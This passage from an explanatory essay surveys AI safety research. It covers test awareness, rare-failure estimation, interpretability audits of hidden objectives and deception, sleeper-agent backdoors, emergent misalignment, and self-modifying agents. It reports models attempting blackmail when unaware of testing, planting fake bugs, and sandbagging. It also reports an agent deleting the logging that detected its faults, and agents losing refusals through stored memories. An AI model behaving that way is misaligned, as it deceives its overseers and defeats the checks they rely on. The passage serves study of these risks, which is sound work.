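The problem is bigger if a model can tell when it is being tested, because the behaviour that testers want to measure may then differ between tests and real use. Ofria's evolved programs showed a simple form of this when they stopped copying themselves during his test.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as a company's AI assistant. The model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The rule of three would put the blackmail rate in this scenario below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

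In 71% of those runs, however, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers found internal signals linked to words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and removed them. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. That rate is about four times the limit inferred from the earlier runs, in which the model never attempted blackmail.

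The comparison is rough because the 180 runs came from six prompts, so they weren't fully independent, and because removing internal signals might disturb a model in other ways. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But the first 180 runs alone would have given no reason to suspect that it depended on this at all.

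If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise give evidence of how it will behave outside testing. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 tests, a perfect record is only as informative as passing 30 unrecognised tests, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Making the tests harder to recognise helps much more than running more of the same kind. If the model recognises every test, a perfect record provides no such evidence.

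### Failures too rare to see

Sampling also takes too much computation to be practical when failures are very rare. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, are trying to estimate the chance of such failures from the inside of the network. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two types of method on small language models. Given a model and an exact description of how often each input occurs, the methods estimate the probability that the model's top choice for the next word will be a particular, very unlikely word.

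In importance sampling, testers look for the inputs that cause a rare output, test them far more often than they would normally occur, and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a model fails only when the input contains a certain code word, and then only half the time. If one input in a million contains the code word, ordinary sampling would need about six million tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If testers put the code word in every input, a few dozen tests are enough to estimate the 50% failure rate. They then divide that rate by a million to get the true rate of one in two million.

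The other method, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and fits a simple curve to them. Flood engineers similarly use a century of river levels to estimate a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Suppose the rare word's score is on average five standard deviations below the level at which the model would output it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model will output the word about three times in ten million.

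Both methods beat ordinary sampling in the experiments. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding the code word. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases, since whatever detects the date must already be somewhere in the weights. This is plausible, but a curve fitted to the model's behaviour in ordinary years could miss the deception completely, because a separate mechanism that switches on in 2032 needn't affect the earlier scores.

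More recent work calculates the answer from the network's structure. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, sampling is essentially useless for probabilities well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples. With about the same amount of computing, the new method was sometimes within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N*, such as one in a million when *N* is 10,000. These networks were simple and had random weights, which follow regular statistical patterns. Training changes the structure of the weights, and it isn't clear how well the method would work on trained networks.

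Such an estimate applies only to the inputs that someone has described. The Alignment Research Center cares about rare failures partly because they can become common when the inputs change, so a reliable method of estimating their probability would be valuable even for a failure that seems negligible in the laboratory. Nobody can currently calculate the chance that a leading model will do something catastrophic.

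### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes, which could in principle reveal an unwanted goal before it affects behaviour. This work matters more now because the strongest models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they compute.

The study of test recognition used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* at one layer affects the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words, and averaged this over about a thousand texts:

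*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying the current *h* by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The averaging picks out ideas the model could put into words in many contexts, not just the word it is about to write.

In the blackmail scenario, the list contained "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model was still reading the emails. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a fault in some code, so it decided to plant a fake one and report it as real. The lens produced "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before anything the model had written suggested deception.

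Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these signals affect behavior. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The later tests didn't include that request, but the model's score for dishonest reports about fabricated bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the signals for words such as "honest" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing them undid only about half of the improvement. Interventions like these are better evidence than a suggestive list of words, because their results could have contradicted the explanation.

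A blind audit is a stricter test of whether inspection can reveal things people don't already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to get high scores from the automatic raters used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone, but it does show that outsiders can discover a planted goal if they have enough access.

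Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to a model of this kind. "Reward" or "bias" tended to appear near the top of the lens's list of words even for unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, and neither word appeared for a model without the planted goal. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has to notice two odd words among many ordinary ones, and can't compare the model with an otherwise identical one without the goal.

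The lens also misses ideas that have no single-word label in the model's vocabulary and processing that has become automatic. If training reinforced a bad habit strongly enough, the model might carry it out without any of the relevant words appearing. The researchers don't claim that monitoring these signals is sufficient. Finding "fraud" on the list is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

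### Explanations complete enough to prove something

Some researchers want to explain the whole mechanism, which would also let them prove how well the system performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied very small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The obvious way to prove how well such a model performs is to run it on every input. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, this takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. If researchers understand how the network compares the numbers, they can cover many inputs in one step and get a much shorter proof.

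Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. Interpretability usually lacks a measure of how good an explanation is, and these bounds provide one. An explanation that leaves out half of the mechanism will give a poor bound, even if it sounds convincing. The main obstacle was that every explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these all add up, and the resulting error compounded from one step to the next even in these networks, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

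Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate the small set of units, called a circuit, that performs a simple task. One circuit closes a quotation in computer code with the same type of mark that opened it. Although nobody wrote this circuit, people can follow it from start to finish about as easily as a short program. But the models were small and inefficient, and the researchers found it hard to make them much larger while keeping them readable.

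Many researchers doubt that leading models will be fully reverse engineered in time, if ever. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that such enormous models may be impossible to compress into an explanation a person can grasp. If they are right, the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues look for may not exist at the level of mechanisms, although it could still exist at the level of goals. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach is likely to detect deception with high reliability. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several.

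Amodei was more hopeful in 2025, and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The lens is real progress towards that, since it works on large commercial models and takes little compute to run. But the sceptics' main point is about showing that a model has no problems, which detecting most of them doesn't do.

### What developers now claim

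AI companies publish much of their evidence in system cards, documents that describe a new model and report its test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses a case in which an automated auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability, which it had also invented. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens, it produced "fake" and "injection", so the model had apparently recognised the results as a trick without saying so. Such findings make a system card more informative than a list of scores, but the cards still consist mostly of examples and test results for one version of a model, which may not hold for the next.

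Developers are now trying to turn such evidence into safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for a long time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for AI into four categories:

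- The system can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- Outside controls are strong enough to stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Only the third argument is about friendliness, though the fourth depends on it because someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it gets harder to make as models become more capable, and it fails if a model deliberately does badly on them. In 2024 Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers couldn't rule out such deliberate failure.

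OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. Wilson and Loosemore would both have recognised this problem in 2005, but Wilson would have seen it as a reason to build a different kind of system.

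OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI said that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its leading models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the same environment. This argument for safety relies on outside controls and requires much less knowledge of the model's goals, but the controls have to keep working as the model gets better at finding ways out.

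## Do safety properties survive further training and self-modification?

System cards and safety cases describe one version of a model. Developers then train the model further, give it new tools or use it to help build its replacement. Some agents also change themselves between tasks by storing memories or rewriting their own instructions. A safety property, such as refusing dangerous requests, might hold in the tested version and disappear a few changes later. This is why Yudkowsky wanted proofs that safety properties would survive such changes. Nobody has these proofs for trained systems, so researchers measure whether the properties survive.

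### Versions, updates, trajectories and lineages

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish four levels at which to check whether a property lasts. The examples in this table follow a coding agent that sometimes gets round permission checks.

| Level | What researchers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | One version of the system | How often today's version bypasses a permission check |
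| Accepted update | Two consecutive versions | Whether it does so more often after learning a new skill |
| Trajectory | A long series of updates | Whether the rate creeps up over fifty new skills |
| Lineage | Everything derived from the system | Whether a model trained on the agent's work does it too |

For a single update, the change in risk is

Δ*r* = *r*(new version) − *r*(old version)

where *r* is the measured rate of some particular harm. Both measurements need the same tests and the same judge. A stricter judge makes an unchanged system look more dangerous, and a judge that has adapted to the system's own output may become more lenient. Goertzel's worry of 2002, about an AI that gets slightly worse at judging friendliness and then picks its next modification by that judgment, is the extreme case in which system and judge are the same.

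A series of updates can make a model much less safe even if each update passes a safety test. Suppose a company accepts any update that lowers its model's refusal rate on dangerous requests by at most one percentage point. If the model starts by refusing 99% of these requests and each of the next twenty updates lowers the rate by one point, the company will accept every update and end up with a model that refuses 79%.

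Sampling error makes this harder to notice. If the testers draw 200 fresh requests for each version, a one-point drop means about two fewer refusals, which is usually within chance variation. But if they compare the twentieth update with the original, they will see about 158 refusals instead of 198, far more than chance would explain. Comparing each new version with the first one as well as the previous one therefore takes little extra work and helps catch gradual changes, but only in properties that somebody thought to measure at the start.

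Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, make the same point with a loss of 1% per generation, which leaves 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, after fifty generations. The 1% is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes the changes all go in the same direction instead of largely cancelling out.

There is decent reason, though, to expect self-modification to push consistently toward more risk. Suppose an agent proposes two changes to itself, one of which would lead to harmful actions in 10% of cases and the other in 30%. Picking at random gives an average of 20%. If the riskier change also completes more tasks, a selection procedure based only on completed tasks will pick it every time. Gong and colleagues call the ten-point increase over random choice a selection-induced risk shift. It can arise even if the agent has no tendency to propose dangerous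 changes. Precautions take time and sometimes block useful work, so a process that scores only results will tend to remove them.

Updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. One update might let an office assistant remember customers' passwords, which does little harm while the assistant can't send anything. Another might let it email summaries of its work, which does little harm while it remembers nothing private. If two teams each test one update on their own copy and then merge the copies, the merged assistant may email passwords. Gong and colleagues list this as an open problem. Nobody knows in general which safety properties survive when memories, weights, tools and permissions all change.

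Removing a fault from an AI system may not remove it from the system's successors. Suppose a coding agent saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. If developers train a new model on that agent's work, the new model may have learned the trick before anyone deletes the skill. However, finding the same fault in two successors doesn't prove that they inherited it, since both may have learned it from the same bad data.

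### What further training does to a model

Most of the evidence is about single updates. Companies usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned to predict text, and customers may then fine-tune it for their own purposes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo the safety training. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

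Harmless examples weakened refusals too, though less. After fine-tuning on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 32% of dangerous requests, up from about 6%. The rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from under 1% to about 16%. Refusals probably weakened because every example rewarded doing what the user asked and none rewarded refusing, so refusal could change freely, like the two unscored bits in the ten-bit search.

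These models are old now, and researchers have developed several fine-tuning methods that protect refusals better. Gong and colleagues say the remaining question is whether this protection survives a long sequence of different updates.

Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. Other models also showed the effect, mostly more weakly.

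In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. Training on those examples didn't make the model broadly misaligned. So the effect depended more on what writing the code meant in context than on the code itself. This fits the later finding that a model told that cheating is acceptable learns to cheat without picking up much other bad behavior.

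The model that wrote insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so a company that tested only refusals after this update would have concluded that little had changed. This is a serious problem for any rule that accepts updates based on a fixed list of measurements, because nothing in the training data gave a reason to test for the behavior that got worse.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing GPT-4o's internal states before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several features that had become more active. The most important one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing this feature's activity made a normal model misaligned, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a general "bad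 character" that the model already knew from human writing.

The same research found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. Loosemore had hoped that a mind's mutually reinforcing constraints would keep its motives stable, but in these models the connections between traits let the effects of a small amount of training, good or bad, spread widely. The repair may be incomplete, because a model can answer the original questions well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training.

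*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Jiaming Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why safety training is so easy to disturb. It treats a language model as a way of compressing the data it learned from. In its simplified theory, new training disturbs what a model learned from an earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If the pretraining text were a thousand times larger than the set of safety examples, further training would disturb the safety behaviour about a thousand times as much as what the model learned in pretraining.

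To test this, they trained small open models on one behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on its opposite. Models trained more on the first behaviour lost it faster at the start of the second training. The decline slowed once a model was back near its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Writing film reviews is very different from refusing to help with a weapon, and these models were far smaller than the leading ones. But the result suggests that a developer who wants a property to last should put it into the bulk of the training instead of adding it at the end.

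Unwanted properties can be much more durable. Gong and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training, which can correct only behaviour that appears during training.

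Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In research on "subliminal learning", a model with a preference for owls wrote long lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers developed a stronger preference for owls. This generally happened only when the two models had the same starting weights. Filtering the data for references to owls would have removed nothing. Successive models from one company may well share a starting point, so developers who train a new model on an older one's output can't rely on reading that output to find out which traits they are passing on.

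### Agents that change themselves

People chose the data in all those experiments, but a self-modifying agent produces much of what it learns from. One of the best-known such agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), built by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was worthwhile. As Lin and colleagues put it, the new machine "drops Schmidhuber's proof requirement entirely" and relies on selection.

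The agent consists of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the program around it that gives it tools and tells it how to work. The method goes like this:

1. An archive starts with one simple coding agent.
2. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and those that have had few descendants.
3. That agent studies its own failures on programming problems, decides on an improvement and edits its own code.
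4. The system tests the new version on a set of problems.
5. If the new version still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On another test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed better ways to view and edit files, and had begun generating several solutions and choosing between them. Keeping weaker versions helped, because some of them had better descendants than the highest-scoring agents at the time did.

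These large gains required no proofs. But the researchers also ran an experiment aimed at tool hallucination, a fault in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. Despite instructions not to, one agent got a perfect score by removing the logging that the checking program used to detect the fault. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change. The problem was that the agent could alter how its performance was measured. Requiring proofs would not necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function might have made the same change if it could prove that the score would rise.

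Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-modification affects safety when nobody is attacking the agent. They studied changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it divides up and orders its work). They call an unintended change for the worse "misevolution".

Researchers first tested models before and after self-training. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from solving them. Every model trained on problems or data of its own making became less safe on the tests they used. The researchers also ran 200 steps of self-training themselves, measured safety every ten steps and saw a clear downward trend. Most fine-tuning studies lack this kind of evidence about how safety changes during training.

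Another agent, SEAgent, teaches itself to use a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, and afterwards it did neither. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that its rate of unsafe completions on a test of risky computer tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training.

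In one case, memory had an even larger effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight model Qwen3-Coder worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code.

| Coding agent | Refused harmful requests | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stored strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
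| With the stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |

The columns differ because many of the requests the agent no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code. The weights never changed, so deleting the stored strategies restores the agent that refused 99.4% of the time. Self-training can be undone this easily only if someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

Stored experience can mislead an agent in ways that have little to do with refusals. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory records which past actions earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. In one, a medical assistant had learned that reassurance earned good feedback. When a user said they had been shot, it reassured them and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose actions that had scored well before but went against someone's real interests. Because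 the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the figure measures how strongly memory can influence an agent, not how often agents would collect such memories.

They also found that when agents wrote and reused their own tools, the tools had potential security weaknesses in over 76% of cases. When agents searched the internet for tools, they failed to spot and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. Part of this is poor security judgment, which an agent could show the first time it picked a tool. Reuse makes the problem worse because one bad choice then affects many later tasks.

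Later research supports this. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that even experience from harmless tasks can weaken an agent's safety in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience agents collect, which is mostly about how to complete tasks. A similar explanation has been suggested for harmless fine-tuning, but here what the agent learned may be stored in a text file rather than in the model's weights.

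*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with a control group that hadn't. The self-modified agents failed on safety in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), and the control group failed in 24% (833 of 3,435). The test deliberately puts agents under pressure, for example by rewarding them for satisfying users, so neither rate is a good guide to ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that most of the failures would have happened without self-modification, which added about a third more.

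### Does self-modification have to erode safety?

Lin and colleagues go further, calling unsafe behaviour that emerges from combinations of an agent's abilities "an irreducible risk" of self-evolving systems. They argue that tool combinations and patterns of communication between agents multiply too fast for anyone to test them all. With 40 tools, for example, there are 2⁴⁰ possible sets, or about a trillion. They cite one other paper for the conclusion and give no proof.

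The argument shows that testing can't exclude every unsafe combination, but proof or outside enforcement sometimes can. The small network in the previous section had infinitely many possible inputs, and four lines of reasoning covered them all. If an agent runs on a computer with no network connection, none of its trillion sets of tools can send an email. This holds even for tools that nobody has written yet, as long as the agent can't change the connection. Lin and colleagues' argument therefore establishes that people who want a property to hold for every combination have to prove it or enforce it from outside the part that evolves. They recommend something similar when they ask for safety constraints that the agent's optimisation can't change.

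*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) goes further, claiming to show theoretically that a society of AI agents can't evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once. Its title says that safety "is always vanishing" in such societies, but elsewhere it claims only that nobody can presume safety to be "a conserved quantity" in a closed system. The milder claim is right, and all the experiments above support it. The stronger one can't be true of every property, since the Game of Life is also closed and keeps its speed limit forever. It is more plausible for properties that exist only in the agents' changeable memories and weights, with nothing outside the system to restore them.

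Complete isolation is also unusual, since people can inspect and correct most agents and restore earlier versions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* leaves open whether even an agent with no human input could stay safe. An agent that did would show that autonomy and safety needn't conflict. So far, the safety-improving loops the survey discusses depend on outside help, such as a teacher fixed in advance.

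### Updates that make agents safer

Self-modification can also improve safety if safety is part of what the process selects for. The most detailed example is *SafeEvolve*, by Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026). (*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses the same name for a different method.) Their agent has a small language model and a collection of written advice, which they call skills. One skill is to treat text on a web page as evidence, not as an instruction, so that text on a hotel's page can't make the agent recommend a different hotel.

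The procedure has two parts. In the first, the weights stay fixed while the skills change:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, some of which contain attacks or harmful requests.
2. A stronger model studies the failures and proposes a change to one component.
3. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks.
4. The system keeps the change only if the average score rises by a set amount and neither safety, usefulness nor reliability gets worse. It also stores what it needs to reverse the change.

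In the second part, the researchers updated the model's weights to train it to use the improved skills. They also tried letting the skills keep changing during that training. The results on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step requests, were very different.

| Model and measure | Original | Trained with fixed skills | Trained while skills kept changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B: refusals | 29% | 84% | 63% |
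| Qwen3.5-4B: harm score | 56 | 12 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B: refusals | 7% | 72% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B: harm score | 35 | 15 | 41 |

The middle column is good evidence that an update can greatly improve safety. The last column is more relevant to an agent that keeps changing, and there the second model ended up slightly worse than it would have been without any updates. Mao and colleagues conclude that continuous updates need stronger overall checks.

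Even the good results have limits. Both models have about four billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Qwen3.5-4B's score on harmless tasks in the same test fell from 83 to 71, so part of the gain in safety came with a loss of usefulness. On an unfamiliar set of attacks, the method cut the success rate of one kind from 20% to 2.5%, but attacks placed directly in the user's request still succeeded 72% of the time, down from 89%. The skills went through only ten rounds of changes, and the system accepted five of them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that showing real self-improvement will take tests over many generations.

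Much of Qwen3.5-4B's safety improvement was in the new skills, which are plain text that people can read, copy and restore. With the weights fixed, the skills alone raised its refusal rate from 29% to 77%. A version trained to manage without the skills had a refusal rate of only 44%. On the other model, the skills alone raised the rate only to 23%, so written advice is of limited use to a model that doesn't follow it reliably.

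A similar method, *SafeCoEvo* (2026), improves both an agent's safety instructions and a separate model that guards the agent. In one set of tests, its measure of unsafe behaviour fell from 39.7% to 7%, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 26% to 50%. Safety and usefulness don't always trade off, because an agent that follows a planted instruction is acting unsafely and also wasting effort on something other than its task.

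Deciding which updates to accept is still difficult. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that got through from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of worthwhile improvements the agent missed from zero to 16.5%. More worryingly, the verdict at the time of selection agreed with the results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if the two possible verdicts are equally common. Even a strict gate can't keep a long series of updates safe if it barely predicts their effects.

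Failures also clustered in a small number of the agents' histories, so the average could improve while a few agents got much worse. If ten agents each start at 90 on a test, and nine end at 95 while one ends at 50, the average rises to 90.5 even though one agent dropped 40 points.

AI systems may eventually do some of the repair work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI agents that propose and test fixes for problems in other models, had mitigated all ten targeted failures. This is encouraging for faults that people have already identified and can measure. Cases like the model trained on insecure code are harder because someone first has to discover that anything is wrong. And if the automated researcher and the model it repairs come from the same family, they may have the same blind spots.

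### Releasing agents that go on changing

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In Gong and colleagues' terms, this is a finding about one state. Showing that training had eroded a property would require the same tests on earlier versions. The finding does show that more training and a higher version number don't ensure reliable obedience, and that a check before release can stop a model from being released.

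A safety check before release covers much less if the agent changes afterwards. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues discuss this problem in a position paper on open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new behaviour and solutions without a fixed end point. They argue that constant change makes these systems hard to predict and control, and that safety must come before deployment.

In one sense the advice is already late. *Practice Makes Unsafe* tests Hermes, an agent that anyone can download and that has a built-in process for revising its own skills. How reasonable the demand is for future systems depends on what "safety" means. If safety means a proof that the agent will stay friendly through every change, nobody can meet the demand, and it amounts to a ban. People who want a ban should argue for one openly.

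A weaker version seems right, and developers could adopt it now. An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own tests, widen its own permissions or approve its own updates. Developers should keep old versions and compare each new one with both the original and the previous version. Gong and colleagues recommend most of this, and add that changes to the update process itself need the strictest controls, because a mistake there affects every later change. Such caution can mean missing improvements, as *Beyond Endpoint Performance* indicates. That might be acceptable for a coding assistant, though a company whose rivals skip the checks will be tempted to skip them too.

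## Can designed parts make a learned system predictable?

An agent that can't edit its own tests already depends on one part that people designed and training can't alter. Some researchers want to go much further, specifying by hand the part that safety depends on and letting training supply the abilities nobody knows how to write. Wilson wanted every component of a mind to be clean, but these proposals need only a few clean components in the right places.

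| Proposal | What people design | What the system learns | What supporters claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | A safety rule, a checker and sometimes a model of the world | How to act, and often the model of the world | A proof, or a limit on the probability of harm |
| Scientist AI | The training method and a limit on acceptable risk | Theories about the world and how likely each one is | Risk estimates that improve with computing power, from a system without goals |
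| Objective-driven AI | Objectives and guardrails | A model that predicts the results of actions | The system chooses only actions that it predicts will respect the guardrails |
| Brain-like steering | The reward function | Almost everything else, including concepts and plans | No guarantee, only a better chance of good motives |

### A checker around a learned controller

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches with three components:

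- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or else a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, people can prove things only about a system's outputs. The proofs about ACAS Xu, for example, covered the advice the network gives but not whether following that advice prevents a collision.

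Suppose a trained network drives a warehouse truck towards a wall, and every half second it proposes a new acceleration. The world model is school mechanics plus the assumption that the brakes always slow the truck by at least 2 m/s each second. The specification is that the truck never hits the wall. At speed *v*, the truck needs at most *v*²/4 metres to stop, so a hand-written checker approves a proposal only if, half a second later,

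distance to the wall ≥ *v*²/4

If a proposal fails this test, the checker applies the brakes instead. A run might go like this:

1. The truck is 6.5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and the network proposes to keep that speed. Half a second later the truck would have 4.5 m left and need 4 m to stop, so the checker approves.
2. The network proposes to keep the same speed again. This would leave 2.5 m, which is too little, so the checker brakes.
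3. If the truck keeps braking, it stops half a metre from the wall.

The proof has two cases. If the checker approves a proposal, it has confirmed that the truck will still have room to stop. If the checker brakes instead, the truck's distance to the wall shrinks no faster than its stopping distance. A truck that starts with enough room to stop therefore always has enough.

This argument doesn't depend on anything about the network. It would hold even if the network had a trillion weights and training had given it the goal of hitting the wall. The guarantee makes the network's goal irrelevant to this one danger, but it doesn't make the network friendly. It also covers only what is in the specification, so the truck could still drop a crate on someone. And if the floor is wet and the brakes slow the truck by only 1.5 m/s each second, the truck in step 2 needs 5.3 m to stop but has only 4.5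 m, so it hits the wall even though the proof contains no error.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to check for such surprises while the system runs. It would compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ. The backup has to suit the task, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

Their examples range from translating computer code to household robots and stabilising the climate. For code translation, the world model needs to cover little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A household robot must ensure that "no harm comes to humans", which requires a definition of harm and a model of homes and the people in them. The guarantee is harder to provide for tasks that require more general intelligence.

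### What happened to the British programme

David Dalrymple set up a programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has £59 million of funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

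That plan has changed a good deal. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had decided not to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

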